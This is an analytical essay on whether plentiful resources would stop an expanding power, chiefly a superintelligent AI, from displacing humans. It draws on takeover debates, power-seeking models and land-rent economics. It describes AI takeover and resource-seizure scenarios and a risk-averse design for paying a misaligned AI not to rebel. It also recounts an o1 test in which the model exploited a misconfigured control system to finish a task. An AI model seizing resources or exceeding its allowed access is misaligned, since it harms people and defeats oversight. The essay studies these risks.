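# Does Resource Abundance Protect Incumbents from Displacement by Expanding Powers?

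## What the argument from abundance claims

The argument from abundance holds that a stronger party expanding into a place where others already live will leave them alone if resources are plentiful elsewhere, because it gives up almost nothing by doing so. An earlier form of the argument concerned land on colonial frontiers, but most people who use it today apply it to artificial intelligence. They argue that Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so an AI far more capable than any human could get its energy and materials from space and would have no need to disturb us.

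The idea is older than the current generation of AI. Elon University has preserved a prediction by the writer Charles Platt that robots would move some of their operations to space, where the asteroid belt offers vast mineral resources and nobody regulates pollution. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) argued that AIs will leave Earth for good and that there is no reason for violence between them and humans, because AIs "will have the entire universe in which to expand". TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a speech in which Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, also expected AIs to notice that most resources lie outside the biosphere, though he offered this more as a forecast than as reassurance.

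The LessWrong user mkualquiera states the argument more fully in the post *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*. mkualquiera expects the AI and human economies to drift so far apart that superintelligence might seem to our descendants never to have happened. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2025) explains in *My thoughts on AI safety* why he is not very afraid of superintelligence. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), he applies the idea of abundance to policy, proposing that we develop space faster so that humans and AIs compete less over what is on Earth.

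The best-known opponents of the argument are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, attributes the claim to "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. The online supplement to his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, returns to the question in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* It argues that many things would take few of an AI's resources, and the AI would still need a reason to use them on preserving humans.

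### Incumbents, expanding powers and displacement

In this report, an incumbent is the group already living on and using a resource when a stronger party arrives. An expanding power is a growing state, settler population or AI system that can take what the incumbent holds.

In the AI case, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as one that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines an AI takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power, egregiously against their developers' intentions. He excludes cases where AIs acquire that power by paying humans for it and largely keep their side of the deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the broader term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate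 outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is. The argument from abundance deals with what a dominant AI would do to people afterwards, so it does not settle that dispute.

Displacement means the incumbent's loss of control over its land or means of life. This covers very different fates, and much of the debate goes wrong because some people mean extinction and others mean something milder. The chemist Ugo Bardi, a proponent of the argument, describes confinement in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude. He expects AIs to find better energy in space and leave most of Earth to us, with humans in the temperate and polar regions and AIs still mining near the equator. But his future humans are also "mined out": short of minerals, fewer in number, and possibly back to farming. Bardi presents this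 as peaceful coexistence, but it is still displacement by the definition above, because humanity has lost control of part of its territory and much of its material base.

Another possibility is subordination, in which the incumbent stays in place but works under terms the stronger party sets. Removal takes people off the land they were using. Greenblatt describes an extreme case in which AIs boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping humans alive in a shelter. Displacement can also kill some or all of the incumbents. Greenblatt guesses that, if AIs take over, about half of the people now alive die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction is about 25%. He counts an outcome as extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover.

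In the discussion under his essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares agreed that nobody should write "humanity will die" when they mean that humanity will be confined to the solar system with a low level of technology, though he thought that outcome unlikely. The distinction affects the argument because some ways of sparing humanity take more resources than others. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth's environment would take more of an AI's resources than keeping people physically alive, which would take more than storing them as digital copies. Even if an AI has enough resources to store digital copies, it doesn't follow that it will leave anyone alone.

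### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The total stock of resources is enormously larger than what the incumbent holds.
2. Sparing the incumbent therefore costs the expanding power only a tiny share of what it could have.
3. An expanding power does not take what it does not need, or, if it would gain a little by taking, it is willing to pay a tiny cost to spare the incumbent.
4. So the expanding power leaves the incumbent alone.

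For AI, the first premise is almost certainly true. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* puts Earth's share of the solar system's mass and energy at roughly 0.0003%. Earth also receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

The second premise is a separate claim from the first. The first compares two amounts of resources, while the second is about everything the expanding power gives up by leaving the incumbent in place, including any delay. A farmhouse in the path of a new railway may occupy a minute fraction of the country's land, but what the builder gives up by sparing it depends on the detour and the months lost, which have little to do with the country's size. So the "therefore" in premise 2 needs support that the astronomical figures do not provide.

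Premise 3 contains an "or", and each half leads to a different argument.

### Indifference and small motives

In the indifference version, the expanding power has no feelings about the incumbent and no reason to take anything from it. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) illustrates this kind of indifference with the sea mink, which people hunted to extinction without setting out to exterminate it. Indifference did not protect the mink, so the argument also needs a reason why the expanding power would not bother to take what the incumbent has.

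Proponents have offered two such explanations. One is that the AI stops wanting more. Smith argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself content and would then have no use for infinite water, energy or land. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count that as a failure and build another.

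The other explanation is that better supplies exist elsewhere. Bardi points out that a solar panel in space at Earth's distance from the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square meter without interruption, against an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. *Economic Topology* adds that a fight with humans would use up far more resources than fetching the same materials from space. Soares objects that an AI can harvest both Earth and space. He argues that an indifferent AI would take the biosphere's energy as long as extracting it used less energy than it yielded.

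In the small-motive version, the expanding power would gain something by taking from the incumbent, but it cares just enough about the incumbent to give up a tiny share of resources, such as a billionth, to spare it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for this version in reply to Soares. He estimated that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of total resources, so even a faint preference for sparing them would outweigh the gain. He and Soares disagree about whether an AI would have that preference.

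A little notation makes the difference clearer. An indifferent power takes the incumbent's holding whenever the gain *g* is larger than the cost *k* of seizing it:

*g* > *k*

The total stock of resources does not appear here. It can help the incumbent only indirectly, by making the power so well supplied that *g* shrinks. Now suppose instead that the power will give up a share *s* of its total resources *R* to spare the incumbent, and that sparing costs *C*. It spares the incumbent whenever

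*sR* > *C*

This time the total does appear in the inequality, and a larger total favors sparing. If *s* is a billionth and *C* is a trillionth of *R*, the power is willing to give up a thousand times what sparing requires. Yudkowsky asks why the solar system would need to be large at all if the AI cared about us, since a fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth could keep everyone alive. The inequality suggests that a larger total matters because it allows weaker caring to be enough. A larger total doesn't help if *s* is zero, which is the case he is mainly attacking.

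Greenblatt rejects one version and accepts the other. He thinks that AIs with full power and no incentive to keep humans alive would end up killing all of them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. He also thinks it more likely than not that AIs would have a small motive to keep humans alive and that it would be enough to prevent this. Soares wrote his essay about a completely indifferent AI, and some of the dispute in the comments comes from readers who wanted him to discuss an almost indifferent one. Yudkowsky complains that people switch between the versions. When he argues that a large solar system gives an AI no reason to spare us, they answer that AIs will love us like parents, and when he argues against that, they return to the size of the solar system.

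A third reason for sparing people sounds similar but does not depend on abundance. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2025) models a selfish superintelligence that wants zinc, which humans produce. If it takes everything now, humans produce less later, so a patient AI prefers to tax them if the future output it would otherwise lose, discounted for delay, is worth at least as much as the extra it could take today. Humans survive in this model because they are useful. Abundance could weaken their position, since an AI with an easier source of zinc would have less reason to spare the miners.

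### Total and accessible abundance

A person can run out of milk at breakfast in a country that has millions of liters of it. Most of that milk is on farms, in tankers or in shops that have not opened yet. The only milk they can get before work is the carton in their neighbor's fridge, which is a tiny share of the national supply.

Total abundance is the whole stock of a resource, such as all the milk in a country, however far away or hard to use. Accessible abundance is the part that the expanding power can use now at a cost below its value. Premise 1 concerns total abundance, but what the power is tempted to do on a given day depends much more on accessible abundance, and the incumbent's holding may be a large part of that.

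Both sides of the AI debate recognize to some degree that an AI would at first find Earth's resources easier to get than those in space. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI would start on Earth, where it could use the oceans for cooling and the planet's matter to build probes. A commenter on *Economic Topology* objected that resources in space are harder to get when starting from Earth. The author replied that they were not that much harder, but conceded that peaceful separation could break down if the AI ran short of resources early on, and called the transition extremely dangerous. Bardi says that humans and AIs currently compete for land, but expects this to pass. Even if Bardi and this author are right about the long run, humans still have to get through the period before resources are easier to get from space than from Earth.

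### Frontiers as evidence

Neither the three premises nor the conclusion mentions AI, so the argument can be tried on other cases, and people who write about extraterrestrials have already done this. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) gives the argument in nearly its AI form: a civilization that can live in space would gain little from one inhabited planet, since asteroid belts and gas giants may be more attractive and an attempt at extermination might leave survivors who later become a threat. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) answers a related claim by pointing out that great empires in human history have taken an interest in small and unpromising territories, often because their technology made conquest easy. Similarly, conquering Earth might not be worth a large part of an alien battle fleet, but it could still be worth the trouble if a few students could do it with borrowed lab equipment.

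Frontier history can test the argument in the same way. If abundance is enough to protect incumbents, it should have protected them where settlers had plenty of other land to go to. One clear case where it did not would show that abundance alone does not guarantee protection, and the United States is the obvious candidate. We could not infer from such a case how likely an AI is to behave as the settlers did. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) collects reference classes for AI risk, which are groups of comparable past cases that can serve as a starting point for a forecast. He grants that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

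Only some conquests are relevant tests of the argument. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that gathers historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, includes the British colonization of Australia and Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire. The Inca case shows how a small force can bring down a large state, but it has little bearing on abundance, because the Spaniards wanted the empire's own wealth and labor, which they could not have found on empty land. Australia is more relevant, because the settlers wanted land and the continent was large.

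Even the best frontier cases differ from AI in important ways. Settlers needed land with good soil, fresh water and a bearable climate, and incumbents tended to live there already. An AI needs energy, matter and a way to get rid of heat, and it can find them in places that would kill a person. This makes the frontier record look too pessimistic as a guide to AI. On the other hand, settlers breathed the same air as the people they displaced, which limited how much of the environment they could ruin without harming themselves. A machine doesn't need to breathe, so it wouldn't face that limit.

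Settlers and incumbents were also the same species. They could marry, trade, learn each other's languages and appeal to a common morality, and some settlers did object to what was happening. An AI might not be moved by any of this. But being the same species also meant that both groups wanted the same things from the same places. Bardi applies this point to the Neanderthals. He thinks they disappeared because their way of life overlapped too much with ours, while chimpanzees held on in forests where humans did not want to live.

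Disease is the hardest difference to allow for. Epidemics that arrived with Europeans killed very large numbers of incumbents, whether or not anyone intended it, and left the survivors less able to resist. Disease had already weakened the Inca when Pizarro arrived. Some frontier displacement therefore reflects infection more than any decision to take land, so a simple count of outcomes will exaggerate how often expanding powers chose to take what they could have left. An AI does not spread disease by accident, though Greenblatt mentions a pandemic as something a rogue AI might find useful.

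## Why a small share of the total is no reason to leave it

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. The figure comes from simple geometry. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6.4 million meters, and by the time sunlight gets this far it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 150 billion meters. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of the sphere gives Earth's share. (*If Anyone Builds It* also puts it at 0.0000045 percent, which is a hundred times too high.)

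In MIRI's 2024 *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to the same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune. Arnault had about $170 billion, so that share is $77.18. If an AI built a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around the Sun), Yudkowsky thinks asking it to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight would be like asking Arnault for $77, which he would refuse to give even though he could easily afford it.

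Yudkowsky disputes the inference from "this is a tiny share" to "this is not worth taking" for an AI that does not care about humans at all. One weakness of that inference is that a tiny share can be a very large amount. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 170,000 trillion watts, roughly nine thousand times the rate at which humanity uses energy. An AI that already had the rest of the Sun's output could still do a great deal with that energy.

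### When taking pays

The total drops out of an indifferent power's decision because, as Soares pointed out in *But why would the AI kill us?*, it can harvest both Earth and space. Let *R* be what the expanding power gets from everywhere else, *r* what it would get from the incumbent, and *c* the part of the cost of taking that it pays in the same resource. If it leaves the incumbent alone, it has *R*. If it takes, it has *R* + *r* − *c*. So it does better by taking whenever

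*r* > *c*

If a power can use 0.2 units of energy to collect 1 unit, it gains 0.8 units, whether it started with a thousand or a trillion.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give rough numbers for *r*. A square meter of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square meter holds about a hundred million joules in plants and other living matter. Burning the biosphere would therefore yield about ten days' worth of sunlight, once, so most of the long-run gain would come from the sunlight itself. They reply to Tipler that even if an AI could gather far more energy in the asteroid belt, he would have to show that stripping Earth as well would use more resources than it yields. They find that implausible, since humans already live on a surplus from the same biosphere.

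They also built a toy model, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of *m* bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, where we can suppose humans live, and it doesn't care what happens there. As long as the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all of the humans' bits, or all but one. Adding regions doesn't help the humans, because it usually adds zeros to spend energy on, which makes this condition easier to meet.

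This agent has a fixed goal and perfect knowledge, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their model may have little bearing on what a particular limited algorithm would do. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, lists their work among several attempts to prove that AIs will seek power, and questions how much such proofs establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the narrower result that having more options cannot lower the best value an agent can expect, provided that its old options stay available, keep their value and take no more to carry out than before. Acquiring resources in practice can break those conditions, because it takes time and may provoke a response.

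Such losses can outweigh the gain from taking the incumbent's resources. So can the loss of anything the incumbent would have gone on producing, which is why Thompson finds that a patient AI might prefer taxing humans to robbing them. But these losses depend on what the incumbent can do, so a large supply of resources elsewhere doesn't create them.

### When the total matters

The rule changes if taking also has a drawback besides the resources it uses, such as risk, the attention it requires or moral qualms. Call this drawback *k*, and suppose it stays the same however rich the power becomes. To compare *k* with a gain in resources, we need to know how much the power values an extra unit of the resource.

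If its utility is linear, it values every unit equally. It takes whenever *r* − *c* is larger than *k*, and *R* drops out again. If its utility is logarithmic, it values each doubling of its resources equally, so an extra unit means less to it the more it has. Leaving *c* aside, it takes only if

ln((*R* + *r*)/*R*) > *k*

Now suppose *r* = 1 and *k* = 0.0005. A power with *R* = 1,000 gains about 0.001 by taking, which is more than *k*, so it takes. A power with *R* = 10,000 gains only about 0.0001, so it leaves the incumbent alone. The threshold is roughly *R* = 2,000. In this case abundance does protect the incumbent, without any change in the incumbent's strength or the power's goodwill.

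Diminishing returns alone don't produce this result. If *k* is zero, a power with logarithmic utility takes whenever *r* > *c*, just as one with linear utility does, because it still prefers more to less. So the argument works only if taking has some non-resource cost that would apply even to a power with no feelings about the incumbent.

Our assumption of indifference rules out scruples, at least toward the incumbent. Attention limits a person, who has only so many hours in a day. For an AI, attention is mostly computation, which it can get more of by using energy and matter, so it belongs in *c*.

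That leaves risk, which can deter even a power with linear utility if attacking the incumbent endangers everything it has. If an attack has a probability *p* of costing the power its whole stock *R*, the expected loss is *pR*, which grows with the size of that stock. For Earth's sunlight, a chance of more than one in 2.2 billion of losing everything would make the expected loss larger than the gain.

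Christiano doubts that a dominant AI would face even that much risk. He estimates that a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and bring its chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion. Risk can also be a reason for an AI to take humanity's share. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks it would be easier to disassemble them than to guard against that. Another commenter replied that several superintelligent police officers per human would still use very few resources. That is a good answer if the AI has some reason to keep us alive, but an indifferent AI would either guard us or kill us, depending on which took fewer resources.

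In the LessWrong comments on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, one critic gives a fuller list of the drawbacks for an AI of killing humans. People would fight back, the AI might have to overcome laws and norms against preying on others, and other AIs might stop trusting it. He adds that even if these drawbacks were small, the AI would have no reason to kill people if the benefit were smaller still. He says the benefit is small because other raw materials are almost perfect substitutes for the atoms in a human body.

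He is right that the benefit of taking has to exceed the cost. But an AI could take far more than a body's atoms, including the planet and its sunlight. If it wants as many units of a resource as it can get, an extra unit still has value even when there are good substitutes. His case is strongest where other powerful agents would punish the taking, but then the incumbent's protection comes from those agents.

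### Diminishing returns

We don't know whether an AI would value resources linearly, but developers might be able to influence it. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to have sharply diminishing returns to resources, with a utility function of the form

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth and *α* sets how quickly it stops caring about more. With wealth in dollars and *α* = 0.01, utility is already close to its ceiling of 1 at a few hundred dollars. With the earlier values of *r* and *k*, such an AI would stop taking once it had about $300.

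Risk aversion is meant to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. In one example, an AI gives a rebellion a 50 percent chance of success and thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it. An AI with linear utility would want about 98 percent of the universe, while a risk-averse AI would settle for about $394, or around ten cents a day.

This result supports the argument from abundance less than it appears to, because it has very little to do with the total stock of resources. With this utility function, an AI's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on how rich it already is. It holds back because rebellion might fail. Forethought accepts that an AI almost certain of success would rebel anyway, and the argument from abundance is supposed to reassure people about that kind of AI.

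Some evidence suggests that training can produce such preferences. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of an AI for which money and computing power have steeply diminishing value. They then trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to respond without the description as they would with it. One test question offered the model a choice between an 86 percent chance of winning $28,000 and a 78 percent chance of winning $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 if the chosen gamble failed. A model with the intended preferences should choose the gamble with the smaller prize.

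The Gemma models came close to matching the behavior that the written description produced, while the Qwen models improved early and then leveled off. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on gambles near the point where it should have been indifferent. The choices involved imaginary money, so they are weak evidence of how an AI would act if it could actually seize something.

Dhoot and colleagues also found that all four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards. This could matter because, in Thompson's model, only a patient AI has a reason to spare a trapped population. Training an AI to want less might therefore make it more dangerous by making it less patient. However, a preference expressed on a questionnaire is very different from a policy toward humanity.

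### Satiable goals

A satiable goal is one that a power can finish. The power's utility rises until it has enough and then stays flat, so *r* is worth nothing to it after that. If an AI wanted a thousand paperclips and nothing else, it would have no use for a second thousand.

An AI that wants only a thousand paperclips might still want to be sure of keeping them. It could build a vault for them, then a second vault in case the first failed, then a system for detecting asteroids that might hit either one. Each precaution adds less certainty than the last, but the gain never reaches zero. The AI could therefore have all the paperclips it wants and still seek almost endless security, unless something else makes it stop.

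Yudkowsky describes an incident in which OpenAI's model o1 pursued a limited goal by unexpected means. OpenAI gave o1 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of text from another computer program, but the program failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the text. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that training AIs on hard problems makes them "go hard". The incident is evidence of persistence, but it doesn't show that o1 sought unlimited resources, because its goal was still to retrieve one piece of text.

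His more technical objection is that an easygoing AI might not stay easygoing, because its easiest course might be to build a second AI that works hard. An AI that accepts any plan above some threshold could accept a plan to build an AI that maximizes, since that plan would clear the threshold too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same worry about satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. Satisficing does permit such a plan, but it doesn't follow that a satisficer would choose it over the many other plans that are good enough.

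Yudkowsky also argues that an AI's goals may have a hundred parts, and that a single open-ended part would be enough to make it want every bit of the Sun's energy. The same goes for a population of AIs. If each of ten AIs independently had a 90 percent chance of being content with what it had, the chance that all ten were content would be only about 35 percent. AIs from the same developer may be more alike than this assumes, which would make it more likely both that all of them were content and that none were.

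Even a truly satisfied power offers the incumbent only weak protection. It gains nothing by taking what the incumbent has, but if it also loses nothing by doing so, it has no reason to hold back. It might leave the incumbent in place for a million years, or displace it as a side effect of some minor project.

### Limited capacity

A power may also leave the incumbent alone because it has a limited number of settlers, ships or robots, and all of them are doing something more profitable than taking the incumbent's holding.

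Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow for this in their model. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and also produces new ones. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If the agent can carry out a cheap lunch in the incumbent's region using only resources that its best plan leaves idle, at least one optimal plan involves taking resources from that region. This result does not apply when no resources are idle.

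But profitable work elsewhere usually adds to the power's capacity. Suppose a power has ten mining machines and a thousand asteroids, and every asteroid is more profitable to mine than the incumbent's land. Each asteroid occupies one machine, and the machines copy themselves, so their number doubles every year. During the seventh year every asteroid has a machine, and the next machine goes to the incumbent's land.

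If the power had a million asteroids instead of a thousand, it would fill the last one during the seventeenth year, which gives the incumbent ten more years. By the same reasoning, an AI whose collectors initially caught as much sunlight as Earth does would need about 31 doublings to capture the Sun's entire output. Slower growth would lengthen the process, but the incumbent's resources would still be among those taken.

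So limited capacity sets the order in which a power takes things, and an incumbent with the least attractive holding gets the longest delay. That delay could help the incumbent if it used the time to grow stronger or find allies. But the incumbent may not come last. Nearby resources are often easier to use, so a power could take Earth before most of the asteroids.

### How far the billionaire comparison holds

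One reply to Yudkowsky is that rich people do give money away. Commenters on *The Sun is big* pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is roughly 0.06 percent of his $170 billion and more than a million times the $77 in the example. Anyone who predicted that a man this rich would give a little to the less fortunate would have been right.

Yudkowsky answers that Arnault spends money on things he wants. Even if he handed out $77 at random, he could do so only about 2.2 billion times, and there are far more possible ways to spend $77 than that. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the point with a pile of forty-one stones. You could keep such a pile in your house at almost no expense, but you probably don't, because you have no reason to.

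This seems right about an indifferent AI. Arnault's donations show what happens when a rich person cares about something, and they are a reason to take small motives seriously, but they do not show that wealth makes people care.

Critics also object that humanity is asking to keep something it already has rather than to be given a gift, and most people think taking $77 from someone is worse than refusing to give it to them. Another commenter noted that Arnault couldn't give everyone $77, whereas there is only one Earth to spare. Someone writing at length in the voice of a future AI replied that many others could make a similar claim, including every earlier generation of AI models. He also mentioned the species that humans wiped out and the national parks they set aside, mostly where it didn't cost too much.

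Both objections could persuade an AI that cares about fairness or about its own origins. To an indifferent AI, the difference between giving and leaving alone matters only if it changes the resources required, which it may well do. The AI would have to keep moving a gap in its Dyson sphere to stay in line with Earth, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. It would also have to aim its waste heat away from Earth. Sparing us would then take more from the AI than the equivalent of $77 from Arnault.

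The comparison with Arnault partly supports the other side, because he probably wouldn't bother to take $77 from you even if he legally could. He values the time it would take more than the money. His wealth would protect you, as it does in the logarithmic example where taking anything requires a fixed amount of attention. But an AI that can copy itself is more like a large phone company than a busy man. A company with a hundred billion dollars in revenue will still bill you for $77, because its billing system can collect the money for a few cents.

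## Why nearby resources are worth more than distant ones

How much an expanding power gains by taking a resource depends on the alternatives and their cost. Economists worked this out for farmland two centuries ago in the theory of rent, which explains why a field near a town can be valuable even in a country with far more land than anyone could farm.

### Ricardo and the next-best field

The classic account is David Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Ricardo defined rent as what a farmer pays for the natural powers of the soil, excluding anything paid for buildings, drains or standing timber. He argued that nobody pays rent when settlers first arrive in a country with plenty of fertile land, because equally good fields are free. This is close to the argument from abundance, in which a settler who can farm only one field gains nothing by taking an incumbent's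 if the next field is just as good and empty.

Fields usually differ, though. Ricardo imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of grain for the same labor and capital (a quarter is eight bushels). While there is enough first-grade land for everyone, it earns no rent. Once a growing population has to farm the second grade as well, first-grade land earns a rent of 10 quarters, because a farmer does equally well paying 10 quarters for the better field or nothing for the worse one. When farmers need the third grade too, the rent on the first rises to 20 quarters.

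This calculation doesn't depend on the total amount of land. If the country had a thousand times as much third-grade land, first-grade land would still earn 20 quarters. An incumbent on first-grade land is therefore safe from this temptation only while other first-grade land is free, no matter how much lower-grade land there is.

Ricardo also noticed that better farming could lower rents for a while. If farmers learn to grow the same amount of grain on the first two grades alone, they abandon the third, and the rent on the first grade falls back to 10. But he expected cheaper food to increase the population, which would eventually bring the third grade back into use. An expanding power that becomes more efficient may likewise leave its neighbors alone until it grows enough to need more resources.

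### Von Thünen and the distance to market

Ricardo wrote mostly about fertility, but he allowed that even unlimited land of uniform quality could earn rent if it had "peculiar advantages of situation". The German economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen built a theory around those advantages in 1826. As Fujita and Thisse explain in *The von Thünen Model and Land Rent Formation* (2012), he imagined a single town on a featureless plain, where every field is equally fertile and farmers sell all their crops in town. The fields differ only in the cost of transporting crops to town. Farmers bid against each other for the closer fields until each field's rent equals what its farmer saves on transport compared with a farmer at the edge of cultivation. The land beyond that edge is wilderness and earns no rent.

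Fujita and Thisse point out that most habitable regions have far more land than people need. If nobody cared about being close to anything, land would be almost free. People pay a lot for land in cities because they do care, even though there is empty land elsewhere in the country.

The textbook page *Von Thunen's Regional Land Use Model* gives the theory as a formula:

*R* = *Y*(*p* − *c*) − *Yfm*

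Here *R* is the rent per unit of land, *Y* is the yield, *p* is the price of a unit of the crop in town, *c* is what it costs to produce, *f* is the freight rate per unit of crop and unit of distance, and *m* is the distance to town. In other words:

rent per acre = yield × (price − production cost − freight rate × distance)

This is location rent, the extra value a resource has because it is close to where someone will use it.

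To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an acre yields 20 bushels of wheat, which cost $0.50 each to grow and sell for $1.00. Freight is half a cent per bushel per mile. An acre next to the market then earns a rent of 20 × $0.50, or $10. At 50 miles, freight costs 25 cents per bushel and the rent falls to $5. At 100 miles, freight costs 50 cents per bushel and the rent is zero.

Now suppose explorers discover another hundred million acres, all more than 100 miles from the market. Nobody can farm them at a profit, so they don't add any wheat to the market or change its price. The discovery therefore increases total abundance without increasing accessible abundance. The acre at 50 miles is still worth $5 a year, and anyone who wanted to take it from an incumbent before the discovery has just as much reason to take it afterwards.

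The rent also depends on what the newcomer would do with the land. In a class exercise by the geographer Christine Rodrigue, *Von Thünen's Land Use Model*, farmers can grow watermelons, tomatoes or corn. Watermelons earn the most beside the town, but they cost so much to transport that they are unprofitable beyond 25 kilometers, while corn is still profitable at 70. We can calculate from her figures that a hectare 5 kilometers from town is worth about $4,700 a year to a corn grower and $8,000 to a watermelon grower. In a land market, the corn grower could profit by selling. If the watermelon grower can take the land without paying, the same difference in value is a reason to displace the corn grower. Fujita and Thisse similarly say that trade helps or harms local people depending on who owns the land.

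### What happens when transport gets cheaper

Suppose a railroad cuts freight in the wheat example from half a cent to a tenth of a cent. If wheat still sells for $1.00, the edge of cultivation moves from 100 miles to 500, and the area worth farming grows 25-fold. Land at 100 miles goes from worthless to $8 an acre. An incumbent living there had been safe because the land was too far away to be worth taking, and the railroad removes that protection.

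Railroads greatly increased the value of American farmland by improving its access to markets. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, mapped railroads and waterways and calculated the cheapest freight route between each pair of counties. They found that farmland values rose substantially in counties that gained better access to markets between 1870 and 1890. They estimated that removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 60 percent, and that more canals or better country roads could have made up little of the loss.

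Much of the effect came from farming more land. Chan (2022), in *Farming Output, Concentration, and Market Access*, found that output rose in counties with better market access because people brought more land into farming and the rural population grew. *The Impact of Access to Rail Transportation on Agricultural Improvement* (2012) also links rail access in the 1850s Midwest to more cultivation and higher land values.

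These studies measure what land was worth to farmers, not what happened to the people who had it before. In *Improved Market Access and Indigenous Land Loss*, Chan, Essaji and Gillezeau (2026) found that Indigenous nations lost their homelands sooner when railroads improved access to that land. Part of the effect came from cheaper transport to large population centers, and part from the westward advance of mass settlement, which brought more settlers close to land that Indigenous nations still held.

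This result could be misleading if railroad companies built toward land the government was already planning to take. Chan and his coauthors try to address this by treating the rapid growth of the network as a natural experiment. Their finding is also about timing, so it suggests that distance had been delaying dispossession but doesn't show whether any nation would have kept its land permanently without the railroads.

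### How new land can ease the pressure

So far the price of wheat in the example has stayed at $1.00, but it will probably fall if farmers bring 25 times as much land into use. A lower price reduces the value of land close to the market. How far the price falls depends on how much more wheat people want to buy. The table shows the rent per acre before the railroad and at three possible prices afterwards.

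| Distance from market | Before the railroad, wheat at $1.00 | After, wheat at $1.00 | After, wheat at $0.70 | After, wheat at $0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 miles | $10 | $10 | $4 | $2 |
| 50 miles | $5 | $9 | $3 | $1 |
| 100 miles | $0 | $8 | $2 | $0 |
| 200 miles | $0 | $6 | $0 | $0 |
| Edge of cultivation | 100 miles | 500 miles | 200 miles | 100 miles |

In the last column, people buy exactly as much wheat as before. The edge of cultivation stays where it was, so nobody has a new reason to move outward, and land next to the market loses four-fifths of its value. Displacing an incumbent at 50 miles is worth much less than before. If the price falls only to $0.70, land within 75 miles of the market loses value and land between 75 and 200 miles gains it, so cheaper transport makes the nearer incumbents safer and the farther ones less safe.

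Something like this happened when American, Canadian and Argentine grain reached Britain in the nineteenth century. Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846, and steamships and railways later made imports even cheaper. Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024), in *The Distributional Consequences of Trade*, compared more than ten thousand parishes in England and Wales. The price of wheat relative to meat, wool and other pastoral products fell by about 15 percent from 1846 to 1871 and by another 26 percent by 1901. By then, property values in the parishes best suited to wheat were 24 percent lower than if they had kept pace with values in the parishes least suited to it. O'Rourke (1997), in *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913*, found that cheap grain lowered rents throughout Europe.

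Access to new land therefore eased the pressure on old land. British farmers cut the area under cereals by 29 percent between 1871 and 1901 and turned more land over to grazing. But the people being displaced by the expansion were across the Atlantic and got no such relief. O'Rourke, Taylor and Williamson (1996), in *Factor Price Convergence in the Late Nineteenth Century*, found that wages rose sharply relative to land rents in the Old World, while the opposite happened in the New. Land on the American plains became more valuable as land became less scarce for the English.

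Even in England, cheaper land hurt some of the people who lived on it. Parishes suited to wheat also lost about 18 percent of their population relative to other parishes, as people lost their farm work and moved to the towns, even though nobody had seized their land.

### Idle land closer to the center

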